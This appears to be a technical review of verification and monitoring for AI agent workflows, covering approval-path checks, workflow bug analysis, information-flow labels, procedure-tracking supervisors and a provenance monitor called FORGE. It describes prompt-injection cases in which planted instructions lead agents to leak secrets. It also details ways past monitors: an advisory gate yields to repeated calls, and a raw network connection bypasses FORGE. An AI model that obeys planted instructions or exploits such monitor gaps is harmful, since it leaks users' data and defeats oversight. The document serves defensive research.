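The deletion test is too weak when it matters who approves. If a developer mistakenly wires the exit for refunds above $200 to the clerk, every refund above $100 still goes through some approval, so the workflow passes the test. A $240 refund then goes out with only the clerk's approval.

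Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, therefore require a cut for each branch. They attach a "path obligation" to every path that leads to an irreversible action. It consists of a condition that identifies the path, the type of approval required and the steps that may supply it. For the refund workflow, the obligations would be:

| Path | Required approval | Step that may supply it |
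|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | Automatic rule | Compare amount |
| Above $100, up to $200 | Clerk | Clerk approves |
| Above $200 | Manager | Manager approves |

One way to check the rows is to take them one at a time, keep only the matching exit from the comparison, delete the step in the last column and search for a path to the payment. In the miswired graph, the search for refunds above $200 reaches the payment through the clerk, so the third row fails. This method also removes the need to split the payment node. At run time, before the action, their design compares the path the run took with the obligations.

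Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their validator on 999 synthetic plans with 333 different branching layouts. Some plans were sound, and others had no approval, the wrong type of approval, or approval on only some of the paths. The validator made no mistakes. Because the researchers generated both the plans and the faults, they call this a unit test of the algorithm and make no claim about whether the validator resists real bypasses. The validator accepts only graphs without cycles, so a developer has to unroll a retry loop into a fixed number of copies. For example, a payment with up to three attempts becomes three payment steps in a row.

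### Rules about order

For other rules about order, a program can combine the graph with the rule's automaton. For "identify before fetching the order", which has a two-state automaton, the program pairs each node with each state. It starts at the entry in the state "unidentified" and follows the edges, updating the state as it goes. If it reaches "fetch order" in the state "unidentified", some path through the graph breaks the rule. The search has few pairs to visit; the largest that Xavier and colleagues report covered 24, on a graph of 12 nodes with a two-state automaton.

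If the extracted graph matches the program that executes, every run follows a path through the graph, so when the search finds no violation, no run can contain one. The search may also report violations that can't happen, because some paths in the graph may be impossible in practice. For example, if one router sends refunds above $100 to the clerk and a later router sends refunds below $50 to a fast queue, no refund can take both exits, but the search will still follow that path. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

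Rules need careful wording here too. Their policy language has no operators for the past, and their "deploy approval" policy requires an approval only between one deployment and the next, so a graph that deploys once without approval satisfies it.

They tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. Five had structural faults such as dead ends, and ten had no human step. These figures show what the tool can detect but do not measure how common such faults are.

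### Workflow bugs in real projects

In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 reports from the bug trackers of 13 open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and the visual builder Flowise. They classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how a developer had connected the steps, and set aside problems with configuration, environment or model quality.

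About a quarter of the workflow bugs were visible from the topology alone, meaning which nodes and edges exist. The rest depended on how the steps behave, such as whether an input is mandatory or how a field merges two values written at the same time. A fault counted as a workflow bug only if it left a mark in the workflow's static description and the fix removed that mark. The sample therefore contains only bugs that a static tool could in principle find, so the quarter is not a share of all agent failures.

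Chen and colleagues sort the bugs into six categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | A refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step never becomes ready, or a loop has no exit | No edge leads to the receipt step |
| Broken data handoffs | A step passes on data that the next step can't accept | The lookup returns the price as text, and the payment step needs a number |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router names a missing step, or alternative branches both run | The router returns "approval", but the node's name is "approve" |
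| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite each other's values or read them too early | Two parallel fraud checks write to one field, and one result disappears |
| Unwired subflows | A nested workflow lacks an input that it needs | The approval subflow never receives the amount |
| Role and interrupt violations | A step has powers beyond its role, or a pause for a person comes at the wrong point | The step that only routes requests also has the payment tool |

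Business process researchers have checked workflows for related faults since the 1990s. According to Chen and colleagues, agents introduce new causes of these faults, because a model may supply the name of the next step or the value that ends a loop.

Their analyser, APSIS, translates workflows from six frameworks into a common form with nodes, typed edges, shared fields and labels for behaviour. It then applies 12 detectors written as logical rules. The main rule for lost updates flags two steps that write to the same last-value-wins field when the graph has no path from either step to the other. As printed, this rule also matches "pay small" and "pay large" if both write to the payment reference field, although the two never run together. Unless the implementation excludes such pairs, it will raise false alarms.

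To evaluate APSIS, Chen and colleagues built 135 benchmarks, each with a faulty workflow and its corrected version. APSIS flagged 84% of the faulty workflows (its recall) and 8% of the corrected ones, and 91% of its alarms were right (its precision). With only the structural detectors, which check topology and data types, recall fell to 50%; the behavioural detectors found another 46 bugs. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 faulty workflows. Three language models given the same workflows flagged 77–88% of the faulty ones, but also 49–67% of the corrected ones.

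The 91% precision depends on the even mix of faulty and correct workflows. If one workflow in ten were faulty and the other rates stayed the same, 1,000 workflows would produce 84 correct alarms and 72 false ones, a precision of about 54%. That may still be acceptable for a check that takes under a second per workflow.

Outside the benchmark, APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 public repositories. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because the maintainers agreed that the bugs were real. About half of the bugs concern corrupted shared state. In an example workflow from NVIDIA's agent toolkit, parallel steps wrote their summaries to a field with no merge rule, so one summary could overwrite another. Some bugs affect approvals directly. In one project, a shared slot for run identifiers could let an approval resume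 the wrong run. In another, the workflow returned its final draft without sending it to the reviewer.

### A loop with no exit

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a research workflow of three steps. "Research" leads to "analyze", "analyze" leads to "verify", and "verify" always leads back to "analyze". Each step is valid on its own, and LangGraph compiles the graph without an error. Once a run enters the loop, no edge leads out, and each round adds two agent calls.

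To find such a loop, APSIS computes the graph's strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. Here "analyze" and "verify" form one such group. APSIS then reports any group that has no exit the framework would actually take.

A run may never take an exit that exists in the graph. One of the 36 new bugs was a loop that ended only if the model set a flag, with no limit on the number of rounds. In another project, the developers had written a step limit, but the code that enforced it was unreachable.

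Chen and colleagues connect their example to an incident in which agents reportedly ran up a $47,000 bill. According to Anhaia's second-hand account, *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, two of the four agents sent each other requests for clarification for 11 days, and the system had no step limit, no budget and no orchestrator to decide when the work was finished. If that account is right, there may have been no fixed graph to analyse, and the LangGraph code in Chen and colleagues' paper looks like a reconstruction of the fault.

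The sum is uncertain. The weekly costs Anhaia lists add up to $25,658. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the company as GetOnStack, which is now developing a platform for running multi-agent systems and so has a commercial interest in the story. Chen and colleagues also write that a bounded run should have cost less than $50, but in Anhaia's account $50 is only a hypothetical spending cap. The case is more useful for illustrating the defect than for measuring its cost.

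Anhaia's remedies are all run-time checks: a maximum number of steps, a spending limit for each conversation, and an alarm when an agent repeats a call with identical arguments. These checks work without a graph, and they also stop a loop that has an exit the model never takes.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph contains the comparison with $100 but not the amount a particular run will compare. All the tests above therefore pass even if the model's summary gives $95 instead of $140. The graph also doesn't show what happens inside a node.

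A check before the run can't verify that the workflow will stay within the daily limit of $250, because that depends on what other runs have paid. It also can't cover steps that the program adds later. Some frameworks allow a program to change the graph during execution, and Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantees no longer hold unless somebody verifies the changed graph.

Routers are hard to check even when the graph is fixed, because their code may compute the name of the next step. If the front end for a framework can work out all the possible targets, APSIS treats each one as a step that might run. It treats any unresolved edge as unsafe. This avoids missing a dangerous route but can produce alarms about routes that don't exist.

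Agent loops have the least structure to analyse. If the model chooses every step, the graph is one model node with edges to and from each tool. The payment tool is still reachable when the approval tool is deleted, so the dominance test fails for every agent of this kind, including agents that have never skipped an approval. The result is correct, since nothing in the program forces approval to come before payment. A shop with such an agent has to enforce that order with a gate at run time or move the payment into a fixed workflow.

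Passing one kind of static check is little evidence that a workflow would pass another. None of the main rules that Chen and colleagues list for APSIS checks whether an approval covers a payment, so a shop could run the tool, fix everything it reports and still have the faulty retry edge from "ask clerk" to "pay large".

### Proofs about the values that steps pass on

In GraphFlow, Morris and colleagues plan to extend static checking from paths to values. Each step can carry a contract: a precondition, which must hold when the step starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. For every edge from a step u to a step v, the system has to prove that

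Ensuresᵤ(σ) ⇒ Requiresᵥ(σ) for every state σ,

where σ assigns a value to each variable in the workflow. In other words, whatever u guarantees must be enough for v to start.

A "pay" step might require that "the amount is at most $100 or a clerk has approved it". The "clerk approves" step guarantees an approval, so the edge from there to the payment is fine. The "ask clerk" step guarantees only that it has sent a request, so the faulty retry edge has no valid proof. The edge from the comparison is harder, because the amount is at most $100 on only one of the comparison's two exits and the printed rule doesn't use the exit's label. A finished compiler would presumably have to add the branch condition to what the comparison guarantees.

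The proofs apply only to diagrams without cycles or parallel branches. Morris and colleagues leave retries, waits and loops to the runtime, which records events in a permanent log and can check contracts as the workflow runs. They also treat whatever comes from an external system, a person or a model as an assumption. In the refund workflow, these assumptions cover the login, the order lookup, the eligibility decision, the approval, the payment and the receipt, which leaves little to prove beyond the comparison with $100. A proof would still be useful because it would show that the payment's precondition holds if all the other steps meet their contracts, but whether it holds in practice depends mostly on those steps.

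A contract can also specify too little. The paper's worked example calculates a² + b² for two numbers, and its contract guarantees, among other things, that the result is not negative. A diagram that always returned zero would satisfy the entire contract. Morris and colleagues list incomplete contracts among the limitations.

The proofs are still only a specification under development. A prototype without them ran for a year in three clinics and completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs. A run counted as complete once the system had placed its first order in the clinic's electronic records, whatever happened afterwards. The pilot therefore supports using diagrams as programs, but it did not test the verification.

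### Branches that untrusted text selects

When the model classifies a refund as eligible, the workflow takes the amount and card number from the order database. The payment call contains nothing from the customer's complaint, so a check on the origin of its arguments finds only trusted data. But the complaint determined whether the workflow made the payment. This is an implicit flow, in which information affects the outcome by selecting a branch, without being copied.

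Two lines of code are enough to turn this into a security problem:

- Set `needs_clerk` to true.
- If the model judges the complaint urgent, set `needs_clerk` to false.

The developer wrote both values of `needs_clerk`, so a program that traces only copied data will label either one as trusted. A customer can still switch off the approval by writing a complaint that sounds urgent.

Dorothy Denning described implicit flows in 1976, and in 1977 she and Peter Denning published a method for a compiler to check them before a program runs. They wanted to keep secrets from leaking, but the method works equally well for keeping untrusted data away from sensitive actions. If a program assigns an expression e to a variable x inside branches with the conditions c₁ to cₙ, then

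label(x) = label(e) ⊔ label(c₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(cₙ).

With two labels, ⊔ means that the result is untrusted if any part is. The model's judgement of urgency depends on the customer's text, so `needs_clerk` becomes untrusted.

A condition's influence ends where its branches meet again. If a complaint's language selects an English or a German greeting and both branches then lead to the same step, only the greeting inherits the label. The eligibility decision has one branch that leads to a refusal and another that leads towards a payment. These branches do not meet before the end of the run, so the payment and the receipt both inherit the label.

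Analyzing the code before the run helps because the analysis includes branches that the run does not take. In the example, if the complaint is not urgent, the second line never sets `needs_clerk`, and a tracker that follows only executed assignments leaves the variable with its original trusted label. Its value still depends on the complaint, because an urgent complaint would have changed it.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, applies these ideas to agents. A model that has seen only the user's request writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources and checks a policy before each tool call. Text in an email or a complaint can't add steps to the program. In a stricter mode, CaMeL follows the Dennings' rule, so values computed inside a branch or loop also inherit the condition's label.

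Untrusted text can still choose among the steps already in the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, calls this "branch steering" and acknowledges that its own system permits it. It also cites a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies on branches that a run did not take, the same gap as in the `needs_clerk` example. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that two programming language features, exceptions and dynamic typing, make static analysis difficult and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. An exception can act as a branch even where the code contains no "if". If an oddly formatted complaint makes a step fail, the complaint has determined whether the later steps run.

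Strict labels cause problems when the workflow is supposed to react to untrusted text. Under the policy "no payment may depend on untrusted data", the refund workflow could not pay anybody, because every payment depends on a complaint, which is untrusted. The shop could have a clerk confirm each eligibility decision and treat the confirmed value as trusted. But if 80 of 100 daily refunds are below the approval threshold, the clerk's workload would rise from at most 20 cases a day to as many as 100, and no refund would be paid automatically.

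A fixed rule over trusted data could replace the model's judgement in some cases. The shop can use its order database to confirm that a customer is within the 30-day return period, but not that a coffee grinder arrived broken. For claims like the broken grinder, the shop might base the decision to pay on the complaint, but require trusted sources for the amount and the card. Customers who lie convincingly could then still collect refunds of up to $100 without a clerk's involvement, until they reached the daily limit of $250.

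## Experiments with a supervisor that tracks the whole procedure

A gate on data-changing calls can stop a wrong payment, but it can't repair a mistake the agent made earlier in the conversation. Suppose the shop has a rule for coffee grinders that won't start. The agent must ask the customer to press the reset button and report what happens, and it may accept a return only if the grinder still doesn't work. An agent skips the reset and tells the customer to post the grinder back. When the agent later requests the refund, a gate that has the whole conversation can find the missing step and deny the payment, but the customer has already posted the grinder.

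Some procedures never reach such a gate. In phone support, many fixes require the customer to change a setting on their phone, and the agent can only describe how. If the agent gives the instructions in the wrong order or never asks whether they worked, there may be no data-changing call to check.

### When the check has to run

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves how often a check must run to keep an agent on procedure. In the paper, a partial run is valid if it can still finish in a way the procedure permits. A first deviation is an agent action that makes a valid run invalid. A supervisor's intervention coverage is the set of first deviations before which its check runs.

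The theorem assumes an ideal verifier, which permits an action exactly when the run stays valid and whose refusals are final. Such a verifier keeps every run valid if and only if it covers every first deviation that can occur. If it covers them all, it refuses each one before the deviation takes effect, so the run stays valid at every step. If it misses one, the agent can take that action, and no later action can make the run valid again, because an invalid run is by definition one with no permitted way to finish.

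In the grinder example, a gate on data-changing calls runs one step too late:

| Agent's action | Is the run still valid? | Does the gate run? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the order | Yes | No |
| Tell the customer to post the grinder back | No (first deviation) | No |
| Pay the refund | No | Yes |

The result is close to complete mediation, extended from tool calls to everything the agent does, including its messages. Designers can use it to identify where a simpler gate is enough. For the rule "identify the customer before paying a refund", the agent first deviates when it makes the payment, so a gate on payments covers it.

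### A supervisor that keeps its place

Steering an agent with a state machine is an older idea. *StateFlow* (2024) divides a task into states, defines a sequence of actions for each, and uses transitions to track progress. Someone who understands the task must build the states and write the prompts by hand, and the paper suggests automating this as future work.

PolicyGuide builds the state machine automatically and keeps it outside the agent. Before any customer arrives, GPT 5.4 turns the company's written policy and list of tools into a workflow graph. A program checks, among other things, that every tool in the graph exists and that a run can reach every node. Kang and colleagues then compared the graphs with the policies by hand, but did not edit the graphs. The three graphs in their experiments have between 104 and 158 nodes. Each node specifies who should act, what they should do and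 what counts as having done it.

During a conversation, a second language model, the verifier, runs before the agent answers each message from the customer:

1. It matches the customer's requests with the saved records of open requests, adding new ones and dropping those the customer has abandoned.
2. It takes each request from its saved node and moves along the graph for as long as the conversation satisfies the node's condition.
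3. At the first unmet condition it stops and writes guidance for the agent, such as which record to look up or what to ask.
4. Ordinary code saves the new positions, discards any node name that isn't in the graph, and updates the list of data-changing tools that the agent may use.

The verifier accepts a fact about eligibility only if a tool result confirms it, but it takes the customer's word for choices and consent. In an airline example, a customer asks for a seat on a particular flight and the agent immediately tries to book it. The verifier first has the agent ask for the customer's ID, then look up the account, and go through the trip details, search, payment, baggage and insurance. It authorises the booking tool only after the customer confirms a summary.

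Because the position is saved in code, the verifier doesn't have to work it out again every time. A customer with two problems can also switch between them without the agent losing its place in either. But a model still judges whether the conditions are met, so the saved position can be wrong.

### Results on τ²-bench

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service in 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks. GPT 5.4 was both agent and verifier, and GPT 4.1 played the customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the conversation passes the task's other checks.

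They ran each task four times and reported pass^k, which measures reliability. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With three successes in four attempts, a task scores 0.75 on pass^1 and 0.5 on pass^2, but zero on pass^4, which requires all four attempts to succeed. A company that handles the same request thousands of times has good reason to prefer the stricter measure.

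The main comparison is with *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), an earlier system by the same researchers. It places a verifier model in front of data-changing calls only. The verifier receives the policy, a checklist for the tool and the whole conversation, and either passes the call or blocks it with a short explanation of what is missing. It doesn't save the current position in a workflow.

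| Domain | Ordered requirements in the policy | No supervisor, pass^4 | PolicyGuard, pass^4 | PolicyGuide, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 3.6% | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |
| Mean of the three | | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The second column gives Kang and colleagues' proposed explanation. They count a requirement as ordered if the agent must take an action after the outcome of another required action. For an overdue phone bill, for example, the agent may take the payment only after the customer has accepted the payment request, and must then check that the bill shows as paid. Of the telecom policy's 50 requirements, 27 are ordered, and 20 of those are in its troubleshooting manual. The retail policy has one ordered requirement out of 28. Most of the retail rules are conditions such as "the order is still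 pending", which a gate can check in any order when the agent requests the change.

This fits the comparison with PolicyGuard well, where the difference is 0.41 in telecom and too small to distinguish from chance in the other two domains. It fits the comparison with the unsupervised agent less well, because airline gains 0.16 with almost as few ordered requirements as retail. Much of the benefit in airline seems to come from having any second model check the conversation, which PolicyGuard also does. Three domains are also very few for establishing a pattern, and the researchers classified the requirements themselves.

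### Why the telecom baseline is so low

Without a supervisor, GPT 5.4 reliably solves only 19% of the telecom tasks, which is a surprisingly low baseline. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) left telecom out of their tests in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* because they considered it saturated, with the best score on the public leaderboard above 98%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 98.9% for the same model.

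The strict measure explains only part of the gap, because Kang and colleagues still measured 38.4% on single attempts without a supervisor. The most likely cause of the rest is how much the model reasons before it answers, which developers can set for GPT-5.4. Neither of the two papers by Kang and colleagues states a setting, so the experiments may have used the default. OSS Report's *GPT 5.4*, a weak third-party summary, lists the API default as "none". OpenAI describes a separate τ²-bench test with reasoning set to "None", which suggests that its 98.9% comes from a higher setting. The simulated customer or the prompts may also have differed. Nobody has confirmed the cause, which would require rerunning the unsupervised agent at several reasoning levels.

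The gain from 0.19 to 0.61 is therefore over a weak configuration. With PolicyGuide, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of single attempts, 12 points below the 98.9% OpenAI reports without any such supervisor. A company with this problem should try changing the reasoning setting before adding a supervisor. A supervisor can barely improve the outcome score of an agent that already succeeds 98.9% of the time, although the agent might still skip steps that the score doesn't measure.

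People usually switch reasoning off to save time, but PolicyGuide made conversations take about 5.5 to 5.8 times as long. Its verifier ran 7 to 11 times per conversation and cost between $0.34 and $0.56. PolicyGuard, which runs about once per airline conversation, added 13 seconds and roughly one cent.

### Which part produces the gain

The verifier writes more than 2,000 tokens each time it runs, so if the agent was running without reasoning, the verifier might have helped simply by reasoning for it. Two reduced versions of PolicyGuide test this. One keeps the verifier, its schedule and its saved notes, but gives it the policy text instead of the graph. The other puts the graph into the agent's prompt and removes the verifier, the saved state and the interception of calls. The retail and telecom figures below come from smaller test sets of 40 tasks each.

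| Domain | No supervisor, pass^4 | Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | Verifier with policy text, no graph | Full PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| Telecom (40 tasks) | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.675 |

In telecom, the extra reasoning alone raised the score from 0.250 to 0.350. Adding the graph raised it to 0.675, so most of the improvement needs both. The difference was largest on the 19 telecom tasks that require the agent to make a permitted change, where the full system solved 13 in all four attempts and the other three configurations solved one each.

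Giving the agent the graph was not enough to make it follow the procedure. In retail, the agent did worse with the graph, perhaps because a hundred nodes of instructions distracted it from a simple task. Kang and colleagues don't isolate the reason.

In retail, PolicyGuide solved six more tasks than the unsupervised agent on the 40-task test set, but only two more on the full set of 114, which includes those 40. If the figures come from the same runs, PolicyGuide solved 41 of the other 74 tasks and the unsupervised agent solved 45. The retail gain in the table is therefore probably due to which tasks happened to be in the test set.

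*FlowAgent* (2025) instead keeps the workflow in the agent's prompt and adds controllers before and after each decision that can reject an invalid move. Its own experiments used GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B. Kang and colleagues translated PolicyGuide's graph into FlowAgent's notation and ran FlowAgent with GPT 5.4 on the 40 telecom tasks. FlowAgent scored 0.350, PolicyGuard 0.325 and PolicyGuide 0.675. Using the same graph makes the comparison between FlowAgent and PolicyGuide fairer in one respect, because neither had better information about the procedure. But a graph generated for PolicyGuide's verifier may not suit an agent that has to read it in a prompt. The comparison also covers only one domain, and PolicyGuide's developers ran it.

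Kang and colleagues removed the messages between agent and customer from the PolicyGuard verifier's input but kept the tool calls and results. On airline tasks that require a change, success fell from 26% of runs to none of 104. Without the messages, the verifier could not establish that the customer had agreed to anything.

### Other models and manipulative customers

The airline graph that GPT 5.4 wrote also worked for other models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 0.72 to 0.78, the same as with PolicyGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 0.48 to 0.68, compared with 0.60 with PolicyGuard. A company could therefore change its model without rebuilding the graph. The test covers only the airline domain, where few rules depend on order, so it doesn't show whether the telecom result would hold for other models.

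Kang and colleagues also used CRAFT, a published set of simulated customers who invent reasons why they qualify for something the policy forbids. Over 20 airline tasks with four attempts each, these customers succeeded in 20% of runs against the unsupervised agent (about 16 of 80), 12.5% against PolicyGuard (about 10) and 8.7% against PolicyGuide (about 7). Refusing to accept a customer's claim without a tool result plausibly explains the drop, but a difference of three runs is too small to rank the two supervisors. The simulated customers were also not designed to exploit how PolicyGuide works.

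### Whether successful agents followed the procedure

τ²-bench mostly scores the result, so an agent can pass after skipping half the diagnosis. To measure the procedure itself, two of the researchers separately wrote down which steps each telecom task required and in what order, then reconciled their lists. They applied the rules to all 160 runs on the telecom test set.

| System | Runs with the right outcome | Of these, runs that followed every rule | Share of successful runs that followed every rule |
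|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 79 | 28 | 35.4% |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 23.9% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | 78 | 63 | 80.8% |
| Verifier with policy text, no graph | 104 | 68 | 65.4% |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 63.4% |

PolicyGuide produced by far the most runs that both completed the task and followed the procedure, 90 out of 160. But 52 of its 142 successful runs broke the procedure. The agent that had only the graph in its prompt followed the procedure in a larger share of its successful runs. The shares are hard to compare, because PolicyGuide also completed difficult tasks that the other agents failed and that left more room for mistakes. The audit supports the claim that PolicyGuide gets many more tasks finished, and a larger number of them according to the procedure, but not that it makes agents follow the procedure.

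In retail, the outcome scores hardly changed, but the agent skipped required lookups less often. Kang and colleagues measured the share of data-changing calls in successful runs that lacked a lookup the policy requires, such as reading the order before changing it. This share fell from 47.6% without a supervisor to 34.7% with PolicyGuide. A supervisor can thus improve how an agent works without affecting how often it succeeds.

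### An advisory gate and a fallible verifier

PolicyGuide's gate, as tested, is advisory, which means the agent can proceed despite it. A binding gate would keep blocking the step until its verdict changed. When the agent requests a data-changing call that the saved state doesn't authorise, the orchestrator removes the call and runs the verifier again to produce new guidance. It then stops intercepting such calls until the customer's next message, so if the agent ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through.

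To test this, Kang and colleagues took 13 saved points from airline conversations and forced the agent to repeat a call that the gate had just intercepted. The gate let through every repetition, up to ten in a row, and let the agent switch to a different unauthorised tool. It also let retries through after the verifier crashed. It blocked unauthorised calls again once the customer sent a new message. It always blocked repeated attempts to transfer the customer to a human when the verifier had not approved a transfer.

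In the refund workflow, an agent that asked twice for an unapproved $140 payment would get it the second time. A gate that allows the second request can't enforce any of the safety properties that a halting monitor can. It can still prevent many ordinary mistakes, because a model that skipped a step by accident will often correct itself when told. But it gives little protection against an agent that a customer or a planted text has persuaded to persist.

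The theorem doesn't cover this version either, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The verifier's refusals aren't final, and it runs only when the customer sends a message, so the agent can take several steps between checks. Of the 18 telecom runs that ended in the wrong outcome, eight failed between checks because the agent said it would transfer the customer to a human but never did. In the other ten, the verifier ordered a transfer although the policy offered a repair.

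Making the gate binding would take a small code change, but it would make the verifier's mistakes more serious. PolicyGuard's records include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. In one run, its verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference of $192, and only the airline's own system rejected the payment. In another, it blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of just "yes". Kang and colleagues measured only the advisory version of PolicyGuide, so it is unknown how many legitimate requests a binding version would block.

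Fixed rules could enforce the part of the policy that doesn't need a model's judgement. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses the part of the three τ²-bench policies that can be enforced on tool calls as 45 rules in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. A model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. A shop could make such rules binding for refunds and leave the rest to an advisory verifier. The instruction to post the grinder back would still get only an advisory check, because it is a message and not a tool call. To make the verifier's refusals binding for messages too, the orchestrator would have to hold every message to the customer until the verifier had passed it.

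## Experiments with rules about where data came from

Data can leak even when no agent takes a step out of order. Suppose the shop runs two agents, one that investigates fraud and one that writes to couriers about damaged parcels. At 10:00 the fraud agent reads a customer's fraud file, and at 10:01 the courier agent emails a courier. The email is harmless if the courier agent worked only from the order record, but if the fraud agent sent it notes in between, the email may leak them. The rule "no email to outsiders after reading a fraud file" blocks the email in both cases if the gate applies it to the agents' merged log, and allows it in both cases if the gate applies it to each agent separately. To distinguish the two cases, the gate needs a record of what may have influenced the email.

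### Happens-before and the event graph

FORGE, a monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps such a record (some papers cite an earlier version as PCAS). It adapts the "happens-before" relation that Leslie Lamport defined for distributed systems in 1978. One event happens before another in any of these cases:

- The same agent, user or tool produced both, one after the other.
- The earlier event is a message that an agent received before it produced the later one.
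- The earlier event is a tool call and the later one is its result, or the earlier event is a result and the later one uses it.

If a happens before b and b happens before c, then a also happens before c. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, whatever their timestamps.

The event graph has a node for each message, tool call and result, with an arrow from each event to the events that directly used it. The backward slice of a pending action is the set of events connected to it by a chain of arrows leading to the action. In the harmless run, the slice of the courier email contains the order record but not the fraud file, because no arrow connects the two agents. In the leaking run, the notes connect them, so the slice contains the fraud file.

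A chain of arrows shows only possible influence, since the courier agent may have received the notes and ignored them.

### From a planted instruction to a denial

Palumbo and colleagues illustrate their rules with a single agent:

1. The user asks for a summary of an outside vendor's document.
2. The agent requests the document.
3. The file system returns it, including a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger.
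4. The agent requests a confidential file.
5. The file system returns that file.
6. The agent tries to email an outside address.

They write the policy in Datalog, a rule language from database research. The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x)` | Untrusted input is tainted |
| `Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y)` | So is anything that depends on a tainted event |
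| `HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x)` | Sensitive input carries a secret |
| `HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y)` | So does anything that depends on such an event |
| `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)` | Block an external message that is tainted and carries a secret |

Before the email goes out, the monitor collects the facts: event 3 is untrusted input, event 5 is sensitive input, and event 6 is an external message that depends on both. It derives Tainted(3) and then Tainted(6) from event 3, and HasSecret(5) and then HasSecret(6) from event 5. All three conditions of the last rule now hold for event 6, so the monitor blocks the email and returns the reason to the agent. Datalog suits this job because evaluation on a finite set of facts always finishes, in time polynomial in the number of facts.

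The last rule applies only when both labels are present. If the agent had read only the confidential file and emailed it to an outsider by mistake, this policy would have allowed the email. The policy guards against planted instructions, so a team that also worries about careless agents needs another rule.

For one agent that keeps its whole conversation in context, an automaton with two flags ("has read untrusted text" and "has read a secret") would give the same result as the graph. The graph is more useful when several agents exchange messages, or when one event has to cover another, as a security scan covers an edit. In a case study with the coding assistant in VS Code, FORGE blocked every push to a shared repository until each edit had a passing security scan downstream of it, so a scan run before an edit didn't count. The agent wrote a search function with a security hole and tried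 to push it. When FORGE blocked the push, the agent ran the scanner, which found the hole. The agent could push only after fixing the code.

### Two conditions for the guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action denied by the policy will execute, provided two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, which means that every action must go through the policy check. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries, so a raw network connection opened by a tool's own code bypasses the check.

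The second condition, faithful observation, requires the facts given to the policy to correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the people involved. If FORGE misses the message from the fraud agent to the courier agent, the email's slice looks clean and the monitor releases the email. This can happen when a function that starts parallel tasks emits messages that FORGE hasn't registered yet. The monitor waits until its copy of the graph includes the whole slice of the pending action, but it can't wait for events it has no record of. The condition also fails if somebody has altered the stored record.

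When a fact is missing from the graph, rules that require evidence of permission fail more safely than rules that block actions based on evidence of danger, because Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. If the graph lacks the arrow from an untrusted document, the rule against tainted emails doesn't apply and the email goes out. If it lacks the arrow from a clerk's approval, a rule that requires an approval blocks the payment.

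### Tests in which a denied agent could try again

Palumbo and colleagues first tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read. A GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document containing a fake compliance notice, with instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. With only a prompt forbidding such leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE it sent them in none, whether FORGE enforced the rule above or either of two versions of a classic military policy based on clearance levels. The harmless task also succeeded in every trial, but it was to email an internal report to a colleague. The rule against tainted emails couldn't have blocked that, because the task involved no untrusted document or outside recipient. Five repetitions of one attack show little beyond the fact that the mechanism works. Each scenario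 took 7.6 to 11.1 seconds with FORGE, compared with 5.3 without it, and cost less than half a cent.

A larger test used the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with four trials per task for each of three models. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in airline, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. The airline gain came entirely from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Success on those rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while on the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%. The airline results also varied by model, with GPT-5.2 rising from 63.0% to 77.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

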